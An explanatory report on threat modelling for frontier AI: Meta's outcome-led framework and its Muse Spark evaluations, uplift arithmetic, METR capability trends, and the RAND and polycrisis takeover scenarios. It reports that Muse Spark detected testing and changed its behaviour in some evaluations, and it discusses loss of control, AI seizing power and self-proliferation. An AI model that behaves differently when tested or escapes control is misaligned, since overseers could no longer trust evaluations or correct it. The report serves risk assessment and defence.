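# How threat modelling for frontier AI combines catastrophic scenarios with capability projection

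## What threat modelling is and the two places it can start

Threat modelling for frontier AI means working out how the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could lead to severe harm. An analyst asks who might cause the harm, what steps they would have to complete, and where an AI system would help them. Developers use the results to decide which abilities to test a model for and when to add safeguards.

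Threat modelling for frontier AI developed alongside frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will manage the gravest risks from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen firms have published their own since signing commitments at a summit in Seoul. In a typical framework, the developer names a few dangerous abilities in advance and commits to act if a model acquires one. The developer therefore has to judge which abilities are dangerous before anyone has done damage with them. The fullest short account of how developers do this is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

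### From computer security to AI

The term comes from computer security, where it is applied to something that somebody owns and wants to protect. The entry *threat modeling* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of "a logical entity", such as a piece of data, an application or a host computer. In the UK Government's *Performing threat modelling*, a team first carries out a threat assessment, gathering information on the motivation, intent and capability of likely attackers, and then looks for weaknesses in its own service. It does this while designing and building the service, and again whenever a design change affects security.

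In threat modelling for frontier AI, the AI system is the attacker's tool or itself the source of the danger, and the possible victims are the public, such as the users of a power grid or a population exposed to a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly defines threat modelling as a process for anticipating how threat actors might use frontier AI to achieve harmful outcomes and for mapping the pathways to those outcomes. Both this sense and the earlier one are in current use, sometimes in the same document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines threat modelling in a table as identifying "threats and vulnerabilities to a system", while the text beneath the table describes a process for mapping how AI-related risks may materialise. Probing a chatbot for ways around its refusals is threat modelling in the first sense. This report uses the second sense, which covers,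 for example, a biologist working out whether the chatbot's answers would bring a novice any closer to starting an epidemic.

Threat modelling for frontier AI borrows two practices from security work. The first is describing attackers closely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, credits cybersecurity with the practice of characterising threat actors and their motives, and adds an assessment of what each actor could do with a model's abilities. It calls for realistic descriptions of the most plausible pathways to harm and the damage to expect from each. The second practice is dividing an attack into a kill chain, the ordered steps an attacker must complete to succeed. The defence company Lockheed Martin adapted this military term for computer intrusions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks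 in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to set out clear kill chains, drawing on existing catalogues of attackers' techniques.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation assigns them a likelihood and a severity. The paper treats threat modelling as the part of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who means to do harm. An AI system that overloads a transmission line because nobody told it the line needed repair would fall under risk modelling but not threat modelling.

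The boundary is not firm, and Touzet and colleagues note that some sources, including a 2019 NIST document, also count non-adversarial threats. The Frontier Model Forum includes abilities that might "inadvertently lead to harm" and lists autonomous AI behaviour among the dangers that frameworks should cover. Shah and colleagues treat an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent as an adversary. In this looser, now common usage, a threat model is a structured account of how an AI capability could lead to harm and, where possible, how likely and how large that harm is.

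### The Frontier Model Forum's account

The Frontier Model Forum says threat modelling begins with preliminary research and conversations with experts about which severe risks deserve a closer look. Analysts can then work top-down or bottom-up. In the top-down approach, they start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and examine how frontier AI might enable it. In the bottom-up approach, they start with what models can do, now or in the near future, and project how people might misuse those abilities or how the abilities might cause harm by accident. "Effective threat modeling typically combines both approaches", the Forum adds, but it compares no actual exercises to support this.

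Once the analysts have found an area worth investigating, they have five kinds of tool:

- Forecasting studies estimate when a capability will arrive and what might follow, sometimes with the help of superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.
- Expert consultations and surveys gather knowledge of a particular field, and in their most formal version, expert elicitation, specialists give numerical judgements and state how uncertain they are.
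- Workshops bring AI researchers together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.
- Tabletop exercises simulate how a risk might unfold, with participants playing roles and making decisions as a facilitator moves the scenario along.
- Historical analysis examines comparable technologies and what they led to.

With these tools, the analysts narrow a broad catastrophe, such as "chemical and biological weapons", to an outcome specific enough to test. The Frontier Model Forum's examples are helping people of low or moderate skill develop known chemical weapons and helping highly skilled people develop new biological ones. These require different abilities in a model, because the first depends on explaining established procedures and the second on original research. The analysts end up with a threat scenario, which describes one concrete path to a severe outcome, including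 the actor, the steps, the AI capabilities used and the damage. In its later report on cyber risks, the Forum also wants the scenario to name the vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Developers can then write tests for the abilities in the scenario and check their safeguards against the same path.

The Frontier Model Forum reserves threat modelling for risks with four features. First, the model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. Second, the harm must be severe and large in scale. The Forum gives no exact figure, but it mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars and cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. Third, there must be a credible pathway to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one. Fourth, the harm could be sudden or irreversible, leaving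 developers little time to react. The Forum's members generally agree that three domains now meet these criteria: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

Credibility is the hardest of the four to judge, because developers have little evidence to go on. Nuclear power and aviation have decades of it, and the Forum gives five reasons why methods from those industries do not transfer easily:

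- A reactor has one purpose, whereas a frontier model is a general-purpose technology, so the analyst has far more possible harms to consider.
- The useful and the dangerous abilities lie close together, and the biological skill that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone make a weapon.
- The assessment concerns future systems more than present ones.
- Engineers can often work from historical rates of component failure, while estimates for AI are mostly qualitative or come from experts' judgement.
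- Aviation safety deals mainly with unintended failures, but much of the concern about AI is with people who intend harm.

For the fourth reason, no AI developer could yet show that it met a standard like the one used in US aviation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

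### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers reasoned in both directions long before AI developers did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, in which US nuclear regulators made the first large-scale use of fault-tree and event-tree diagrams to estimate how often a complex plant would fail catastrophically.

A fault tree runs from an outcome back to its causes. The analyst starts with an undesired "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and asks what would be enough to cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until the branches end in failures simple enough to estimate. The analyst can then identify the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the top event, which are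 the natural places to add protection. Touzet and colleagues sketch an AI version in which the top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its causes include convincing synthetic media, the failure of human checkers to spot the fakes, and platform algorithms that spread them.

An event tree works forward from a single initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and splits at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. Each path is one possible accident, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. In the AI example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that is very good at phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) without sufficient safeguards. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure.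 The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

Engineers commonly use the two together. The event tree sets out the sequence, and a fault tree at each branch gives the probability that the safeguard there will fail. Computer security has a similar precedent in the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which endorses both component-driven (bottom-up) and system-driven (top-down) risk assessment, according to *Cyber risk assessment in a post IS1 world* from BCS, the British professional body for computing.

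The trees' logic applies to AI better than their numbers do. Jackson and colleagues observe that the classical method assumes an analyst can identify in advance the ways a system may fail. That assumption is reasonable for pumps and valves but fits poorly with a language model, which works in open-ended settings, reaches its outputs by a process nobody can fully inspect, and can produce errors that look like sound answers.

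"Top-down" and "bottom-up" also have a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first. Murray and colleagues use the terms for two tasks within one model when they say that their six-step quantitative method combines them. Analysts choose the scenarios top-down, by dividing up the whole field of risk, and fill in the numbers bottom-up, by linking data such as test scores to individual steps. Analysts could start from a catastrophe, never ask what else current models might make possible, and still combine the two in this sense.

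### Uplift and bottlenecks in a worked example

Suppose an attacker must break into a company's network, move through it unnoticed, and then disable the equipment the network controls. In this invented example, the chance of success is 0.5 at the first step, 0.2 at the second for those who complete the first, and 0.1 at the third for those who complete the second. The chance of completing the whole attack is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. If an AI model helps only with the last step, raising its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance of completing the whole attack rises to 4%.

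The difference is the model's uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves an actor's chance of completing a harmful task compared with using only other available tools. Here the uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of four. The third step is the bottleneck, the step that stops the largest share of the actors who reach it. Of every hundred attempts, fifty fail at the first step and forty at the second. Nine of the remaining ten fail at the third.

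Improving the second step fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8, would also give 4%, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The bottleneck matters because it has the most room for improvement. If AI help makes one step certain and leaves the other two unchanged, the overall probability rises most when that step is the bottleneck.

| Help from AI | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
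| None | 1% |
| First step becomes certain | 2% |
| Second step becomes certain | 5% |
| Third step becomes certain | 10% |

A model could therefore score very well on a test of the first step and barely change the danger. Results in biology look something like this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) combines results from developers' own reports and outside evaluators, and finds large uplift in gathering information, where models now score close to the maximum on the available tests. Uplift over the full chain of steps to a biological attack remains low and uncertain, and has not risen steadily from one model to the next.

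The result also depends on which existing tools the new model is compared with. The 1% is the baseline risk, estimated without the AI capability in question, and the three added percentage points are the marginal risk. If a rival's model had already raised the probability of the third step to 0.3, the attack would succeed 3% of the time before the new model appeared, and the new model would add only one point. Developers differ on whether to fix the baseline at a past date or update it to include whatever is already available. Risk also depends on the number of attempts, so if the model doubled the number of people who tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise eightfold.

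A developer can derive a capability threshold from a bottleneck. This is a level of AI ability at which the developer has said it will assess a model further or add safeguards. In the example, the obvious threshold is useful help with disabling the equipment. Shah and colleagues set the level at the point where someone with the model could do severe harm "significantly" more easily than with the tools already available. How much easier counts as "significantly" remains open. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer has to use its own judgement in interpreting such words, and that they make thresholds hard to compare between companies.

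### What each starting point misses

An analyst who works only from the top down depends on a list of catastrophes that somebody has already thought of. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies look for worst cases in past cyberattacks, surveys and workshops with specialists. Those sources work well for familiar dangers, but they offer much less on autonomous AI behaviour, which has no historical precedent, or on a route to harm that opens only because a model can do something no attacker could do before. An analyst can also reason back from an epidemic to find the steps where help would matter, but needs evidence about models to know whether any of them gives that help today or is likely to next year.

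An analyst who works only from the bottom up knows what a model can do but cannot measure the harm. Touzet and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A test score does not show who would use the ability, against which target, or what defences they would meet. A general-purpose model also has so many abilities that tracing each one to its possible harms soon becomes unmanageable. Murray and colleagues find that an earlier method, which systematically lists hazards from a model's capabilities and knowledge, leads to a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". They add that an ability that looks harmless when tested alone may be dangerous in combination with another.

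Jackson and colleagues describe a subtler distortion, in which analysts who estimate numbers without a scenario to guide them tend to measure what is easy to measure with the available data, whether or not it contributes much to the harm. In the three-step example, they would have a precise figure for the break-in but none for the step that stops nine attackers in ten.

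## Meta's framework starts from the catastrophe

Analysts can guard against that distortion by agreeing on the harm before they choose what to measure, as Meta does. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, sets out how the company decides whether to develop and release its most capable models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

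Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". Its staff, with outside specialists where appropriate, first list the catastrophic outcomes that the company must prevent. For each outcome, they write threat scenarios that might be enough to cause it. For each scenario, they name the enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model would need to contribute to that scenario. Testers then measure those abilities, and Meta uses the results to place the model at one of three risk thresholds: "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical".

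### One cyber outcome, link by link

Meta's Cyber 1 outcome is a substantial fall in the difficulty or cost of a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss".

The threat scenario narrows this to an intrusion into an organisation with security typical of its kind. The attackers might want a ransom or a company's most valuable trade secrets. They enter the network, find sensitive data, gain higher access rights, move from machine to machine and copy the data out. With the model's help, this takes significantly less money or time than it would without frontier AI.

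Meta gives four examples of enabling capabilities. A model might run a whole intrusion against a well-defended network without setting off alarms, write personalised phishing messages on a massive scale, create malware that reliably evades common detection tools, or map a complex network much faster than a professional could.

Testing has two stages. Testers first give the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which it must exploit a security flaw to find a hidden piece of text. They score it on "pass@10", the chance that it solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If it scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and need not test further. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and moves on to realistic tasks, such as breaking into a network of several computers with standard defences, or automating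 any step of the kill chain that is currently a bottleneck for attackers. The "high" rating stands if the model succeeds reliably, for example by completing at least one corporate-scale attack from start to finish without triggering an alert.

The rating describes the model before Meta adds safeguards. Meta may release a model rated "high" only after building safeguards and confirming that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

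At the last link in the chain, testers check whether a model can take over a practice network, but they do not estimate how likely a real attack is or how many people it would hurt. Meta also puts no figure on "significant financial loss". The chain therefore gives the company a rule for deciding whether to release a model, but no estimate of the risk. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Meta withholds the detailed steps of each scenario for security reasons.

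### Four criteria for the list

Meta lists an outcome only if it meets all four criteria below. The examples are illustrations, though the nuclear one follows Meta's own reasoning.

| Criterion | What it requires | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | An intrusion into a company network, which testers can rehearse on practice machines | A nuclear weapon built with a chatbot's advice, since the builders would still lack the materials |
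| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | An epidemic caused by a high-impact biological weapon | A scam that empties one person's bank account |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody can bring about today, at that scale or cost or with that level of skill, without general-purpose AI | Unskilled people carrying out a weapons project that now takes specialists | A repeat of the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack at the same scale and cost |
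| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | The release of a contagious pathogen, which nobody can recall | A rise in unemployment that governments can offset over several years |

A believable outcome can still fail Meta's "plausible" criterion if there is no good test for it. For example, Meta describes a scenario in which AI directs swarms of commercial drones to kill people, but leaves it off the main list for now because it considers methods for evaluating such risks too immature.

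Whether a harm counts as "net new" depends on the baseline. In version 1.1 of the framework, Meta compared an outcome with what people could do using "existing tools and resources". Once one chatbot had made a harm possible, the harm was arguably no longer new, and Meta could have dropped it from the list just as more models acquired the ability. In version 2, Meta compares the outcome with a world without general-purpose AI, so the harm stays on the list. However, Meta uses a different baseline in its definition of an uplift study, which allows the control group to use existing AI models. Such a study therefore measures only what the new model adds to them.

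### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Under version 1.1 of the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Meta chose scenarios that were an essential part of the path to catastrophe, like one input to an AND gate in a fault tree, so the catastrophe could not occur if the model could not supply that part.

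A model could add a lot of danger without meeting this standard. In the earlier three-step attack, AI help raised the chance of success from 1% to 4%. That model would not uniquely enable the attack, because one attempt in a hundred succeeds without it. If two companies released equally capable models, neither would uniquely enable an attack, because the other could provide the same help.

In version 2, the main question is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Meta does not say how large a factor must be to count as material, but a fourfold increase in the chance of success would presumably qualify.

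| Threshold | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop only with mitigations. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with mitigations. |
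| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. Deploy. |

The new wording lowers the threshold most at the critical level, because at the high level "significant uplift" was already close to "substantially contribute". Meta also lowered the threshold within Cyber 1. In 2025 the model had to automate the whole attack against a fully patched network with the best available defences, while in 2026 it only has to contribute substantially to an attack on a typically defended one.

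Meta softened the consequences at the same time, replacing "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". This changed less in practice than it may appear, because version 1.1 already let Meta resume work once it had found adequate mitigations. Under that version, if a model uniquely enabled a scenario, Meta would also look for further barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and could move the model down to "high". Version 2 does not contain this procedure. A model now receives a serious rating more easily, but the rating mainly determines which safeguards Meta must build before release.

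### Whether outcomes outlast capabilities

Meta argues for starting from outcomes because they are "more stable and enduring than the particular capabilities" of any model. As models improve, a list of dangerous abilities needs rewriting, but the aim of preventing an epidemic stays the same. In version 1.1, Meta added that the same ability can be used for good or harm, so judging models by their abilities alone would exaggerate the danger of some of them. Starting from outcomes, it argued, would let a company focus on the most urgent risks.

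Comparing the two versions, fourteen months apart, gives a rough check of Meta's argument. The biological outcomes barely changed. Both versions include the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents to highly skilled people, and the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities. In the later version, Meta added chemical weapons to the second outcome. It also rewrote some of the scenarios and enabling capabilities under these outcomes, as we would expect from its argument.

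The cyber outcomes were less durable, and Meta reworded all three. In 2025, Cyber 1 was the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, with no mention of casualties or financial loss. That describes what a model can do more than what happens to its victims, and it became outdated as descriptions of capabilities do. The comparison supports Meta's argument for outcomes that name a real harm, but not for capabilities listed as outcomes.

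### What Meta concluded about Muse Spark

Meta first applied version 2 to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives the model's score as 79.0% at pass@10 on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. With that average, the model must have scored above 75% in at least one category, which is enough to require the harder tests.

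Irregular, a security company, ran many of these tests independently. It gave Muse Spark 27 tasks that each required a single attacking skill, and the model solved 19 of them at least once in twenty attempts. Irregular then set ten scenarios in which the model had to combine such skills into a full attack across several machines. Muse Spark completed none of them; it sometimes broke into the first machine but consistently failed to move on to others. Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower".

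That conclusion depends heavily on the failure to complete a whole attack. Meta acknowledges that a model that reliably performs single phases could meaningfully help attackers who can handle the rest themselves. The framework also includes a separate test for automating one bottleneck step. Meta has not published these steps, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 19 solved tasks corresponds to one.

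In biology and chemistry, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute to its scenarios, and it rated the model "high" before safeguards. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. The finished product refused 98.0% of the prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity refusal test. The framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable rate. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and released the model.

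The findings hold only if the model behaved in testing as it would in use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed signs of detecting that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release the model.

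The cyber rating changed ten weeks later. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers an updated model that Meta also offered to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, pass@10 | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Attack scenarios, out of ten, in which the model surveyed the network | 7 | 10 |
| Scenarios in which it broke into a first machine | 3 | 6 |
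| Scenarios in which it moved further into the network | 0 | 4 |
| Scenarios in which it reached the final objective | 0 | 1 |

The one complete attack occurred in one of twenty runs at that scenario, or one of 200 across all ten scenarios. The framework's example of a "high" result is one complete attack within ten attempts, so this was close to that level. Meta said it could not rule out "high", adopted that rating as a precaution, and released the model with extra safeguards. It also began to treat Cybench as a preliminary test, since the best models now solve nearly all of it. In version 1.1 of the framework, professional-level success at complex challenges of this kind had been the example of an enabling capability for Cyber 1.

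Meta has since released more capable models. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it held back the most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished additional safety testing (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). In October it announced Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026).

### Catastrophes that build up gradually

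Meta's criteria favour sudden disasters with a traceable cause. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a different kind, in which AI causes several harms that worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales was not writing about Meta, but any framework that examines outcomes one at a time can miss this kind of catastrophe.

The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Bales argues that some would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and leave governments less able to act. Repeated attacks could exhaust public institutions, much as covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who could buy protection would have less reason to fix the problems, and disinformation would make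 it harder for everyone else to agree on what they were.

Bales sees three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that humans no longer controlled society's direction. Or AI systems could seize power outright, which would be easier in a society that was already failing.

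Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately leaves aside ways AI might help, such as better cyber defence. The paper therefore gives no reason to think a polycrisis is likely, but it does show how Meta's criteria could miss a real danger. WannaCry cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million, a serious loss but far from a catastrophe. An analyst who checked each such harm separately could reject them all and never consider their combined effect.

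A slow harm can still meet the fourth criterion if nobody could repair it, because the criterion's two halves are joined by "or". A permanent dictatorship might well qualify this way. It would be more likely to fail the "plausible" criterion, since testers cannot simulate decades of political decline before releasing a model.

Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious and says that other safety and integrity processes, outside the framework, deal with them. There is a good case for keeping them out of a release test, because gradual harms depend on how millions of people use many companies' products, and testing a single model would reveal little about them. But Meta does not say in the framework which processes it means, or what finding would lead it to delay a release. It does list one gradual danger for further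 research, which is that people may come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it.

### RAND starts from extinction

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security, started from a far more extreme outcome. Its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* asks how AI could cause the death of every human being. The report examines three routes: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and malicious geoengineering, which means manipulating the climate to cause harm. It concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

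A RAND scientist writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more tangible concerns than "AI doom". This offers little reassurance about the outcomes on Meta's list, because a pathogen that killed a billion people would count as catastrophic under Meta's framework but leave most of humanity alive.

Whether to start from extinction is disputed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that killing off a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI system in control would not need to act quickly because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. On this view, the loss of control matters much more than how hard it would be to kill everyone by a particular method. Meta's loss-of-control outcomes similarly stop when developers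 can no longer reliably test or monitor a system, and do not trace what the system would do next.

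## Capability trends as the starting point

Meta's tests can show whether a finished model has an enabling capability. A developer that wants safeguards ready before a model has such a capability must also estimate when that will happen, and analysts who work bottom-up start with that estimate.

### Measuring ability in human working time

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, though it is often mistaken for that. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

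METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

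*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β

The left side is the odds of success, and β sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. If β were 1, a task a quarter as long as the horizon would have odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of success.

A time horizon is an average, and a model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

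### From a trend line to a date

To find a doubling time, METR takes the models that set a new record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the number of doublings per day. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This 91-fold increase is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or about one every five months. The line through all the record-setting models since 2023 is a little steeper, with a doubling every 131 days.

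The result depends on where the line starts. From 2019 the doubling time is 196 days, and from 2024 it is 89 days.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold each year.

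Extending this line from 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a horizon of 40 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours after *m* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. The table shows when models starting from that point would reach tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours, under METR's different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Horizon in September 2027 | Horizon reaches a working year |
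|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.6 working weeks | September 2029 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 7 working weeks | September 2028 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10 working weeks | May 2028 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024, as measured in January 2026) | 17 working weeks | early 2028 |

The projected date is not very sensitive to errors in the starting point. If the true horizon in September was 20 hours instead of 40, models need one extra doubling, and the date in the third row moves 3.6 months later. Errors of that size are normal. METR (2026) describes the uncertainty from its choice of tasks as often a factor of two in either direction.

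The doubling time has proved more robust than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's estimate. WeirdML's human times were predicted by a language model, so the similar doubling time is more informative than the difference in horizon length.

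None of these checks can show that the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. The 3.6-month figure shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

Growth may also be faster, because AI now does part of the research. METR examined this from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this well, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR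 found most informative. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach the working-year mark about four months sooner than in the third row of the table.

### The cyber trend and Claude Mythos

Time horizons on general software tasks are only weak evidence about cyberattacks, so the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks a separate trend for cybersecurity. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

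In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. The institute then tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, and it became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

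The releases were two months apart. In that time, horizons should have grown by 19% if they double every eight months, or by 34% if they double every 4.7 months. Suppose, as a rough stand-in for the Firefox result, that the success rate on one kind of exploit rose from 1% to 50%. The odds of success, and the horizon on METR's curve with β at 1, would both have had to grow 99-fold.

Part of this mismatch comes from comparing one task with many. A curve fitted to a mixed set of tasks slopes gently, because models find some long tasks easy and some short ones hard. On a single task, a modest improvement can turn rare success into routine success. The trend was therefore a reasonable guide to average progress, and the institute saw it steepening before Mythos appeared, but nobody could have used it to predict when the Firefox jump would happen. This is a serious weakness for threat modelling,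 because harm often depends on one bottleneck, such as the difficulty many attackers have in writing a reliable exploit.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters who extended these trends have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is at the upper edge of Cotra's January range, but METR measured it on a new set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

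An older set of forecasts concerned dangerous abilities directly. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas:

- persuasion and deception
- cybersecurity
- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to acquire money and computers and to copy itself to new machines
- self-reasoning, meaning the ability to reason about itself and alter its own set-up when that helps with a task

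They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. They also asked professional forecasters when a model would score highly on each set of tests. The median answers fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the capability.

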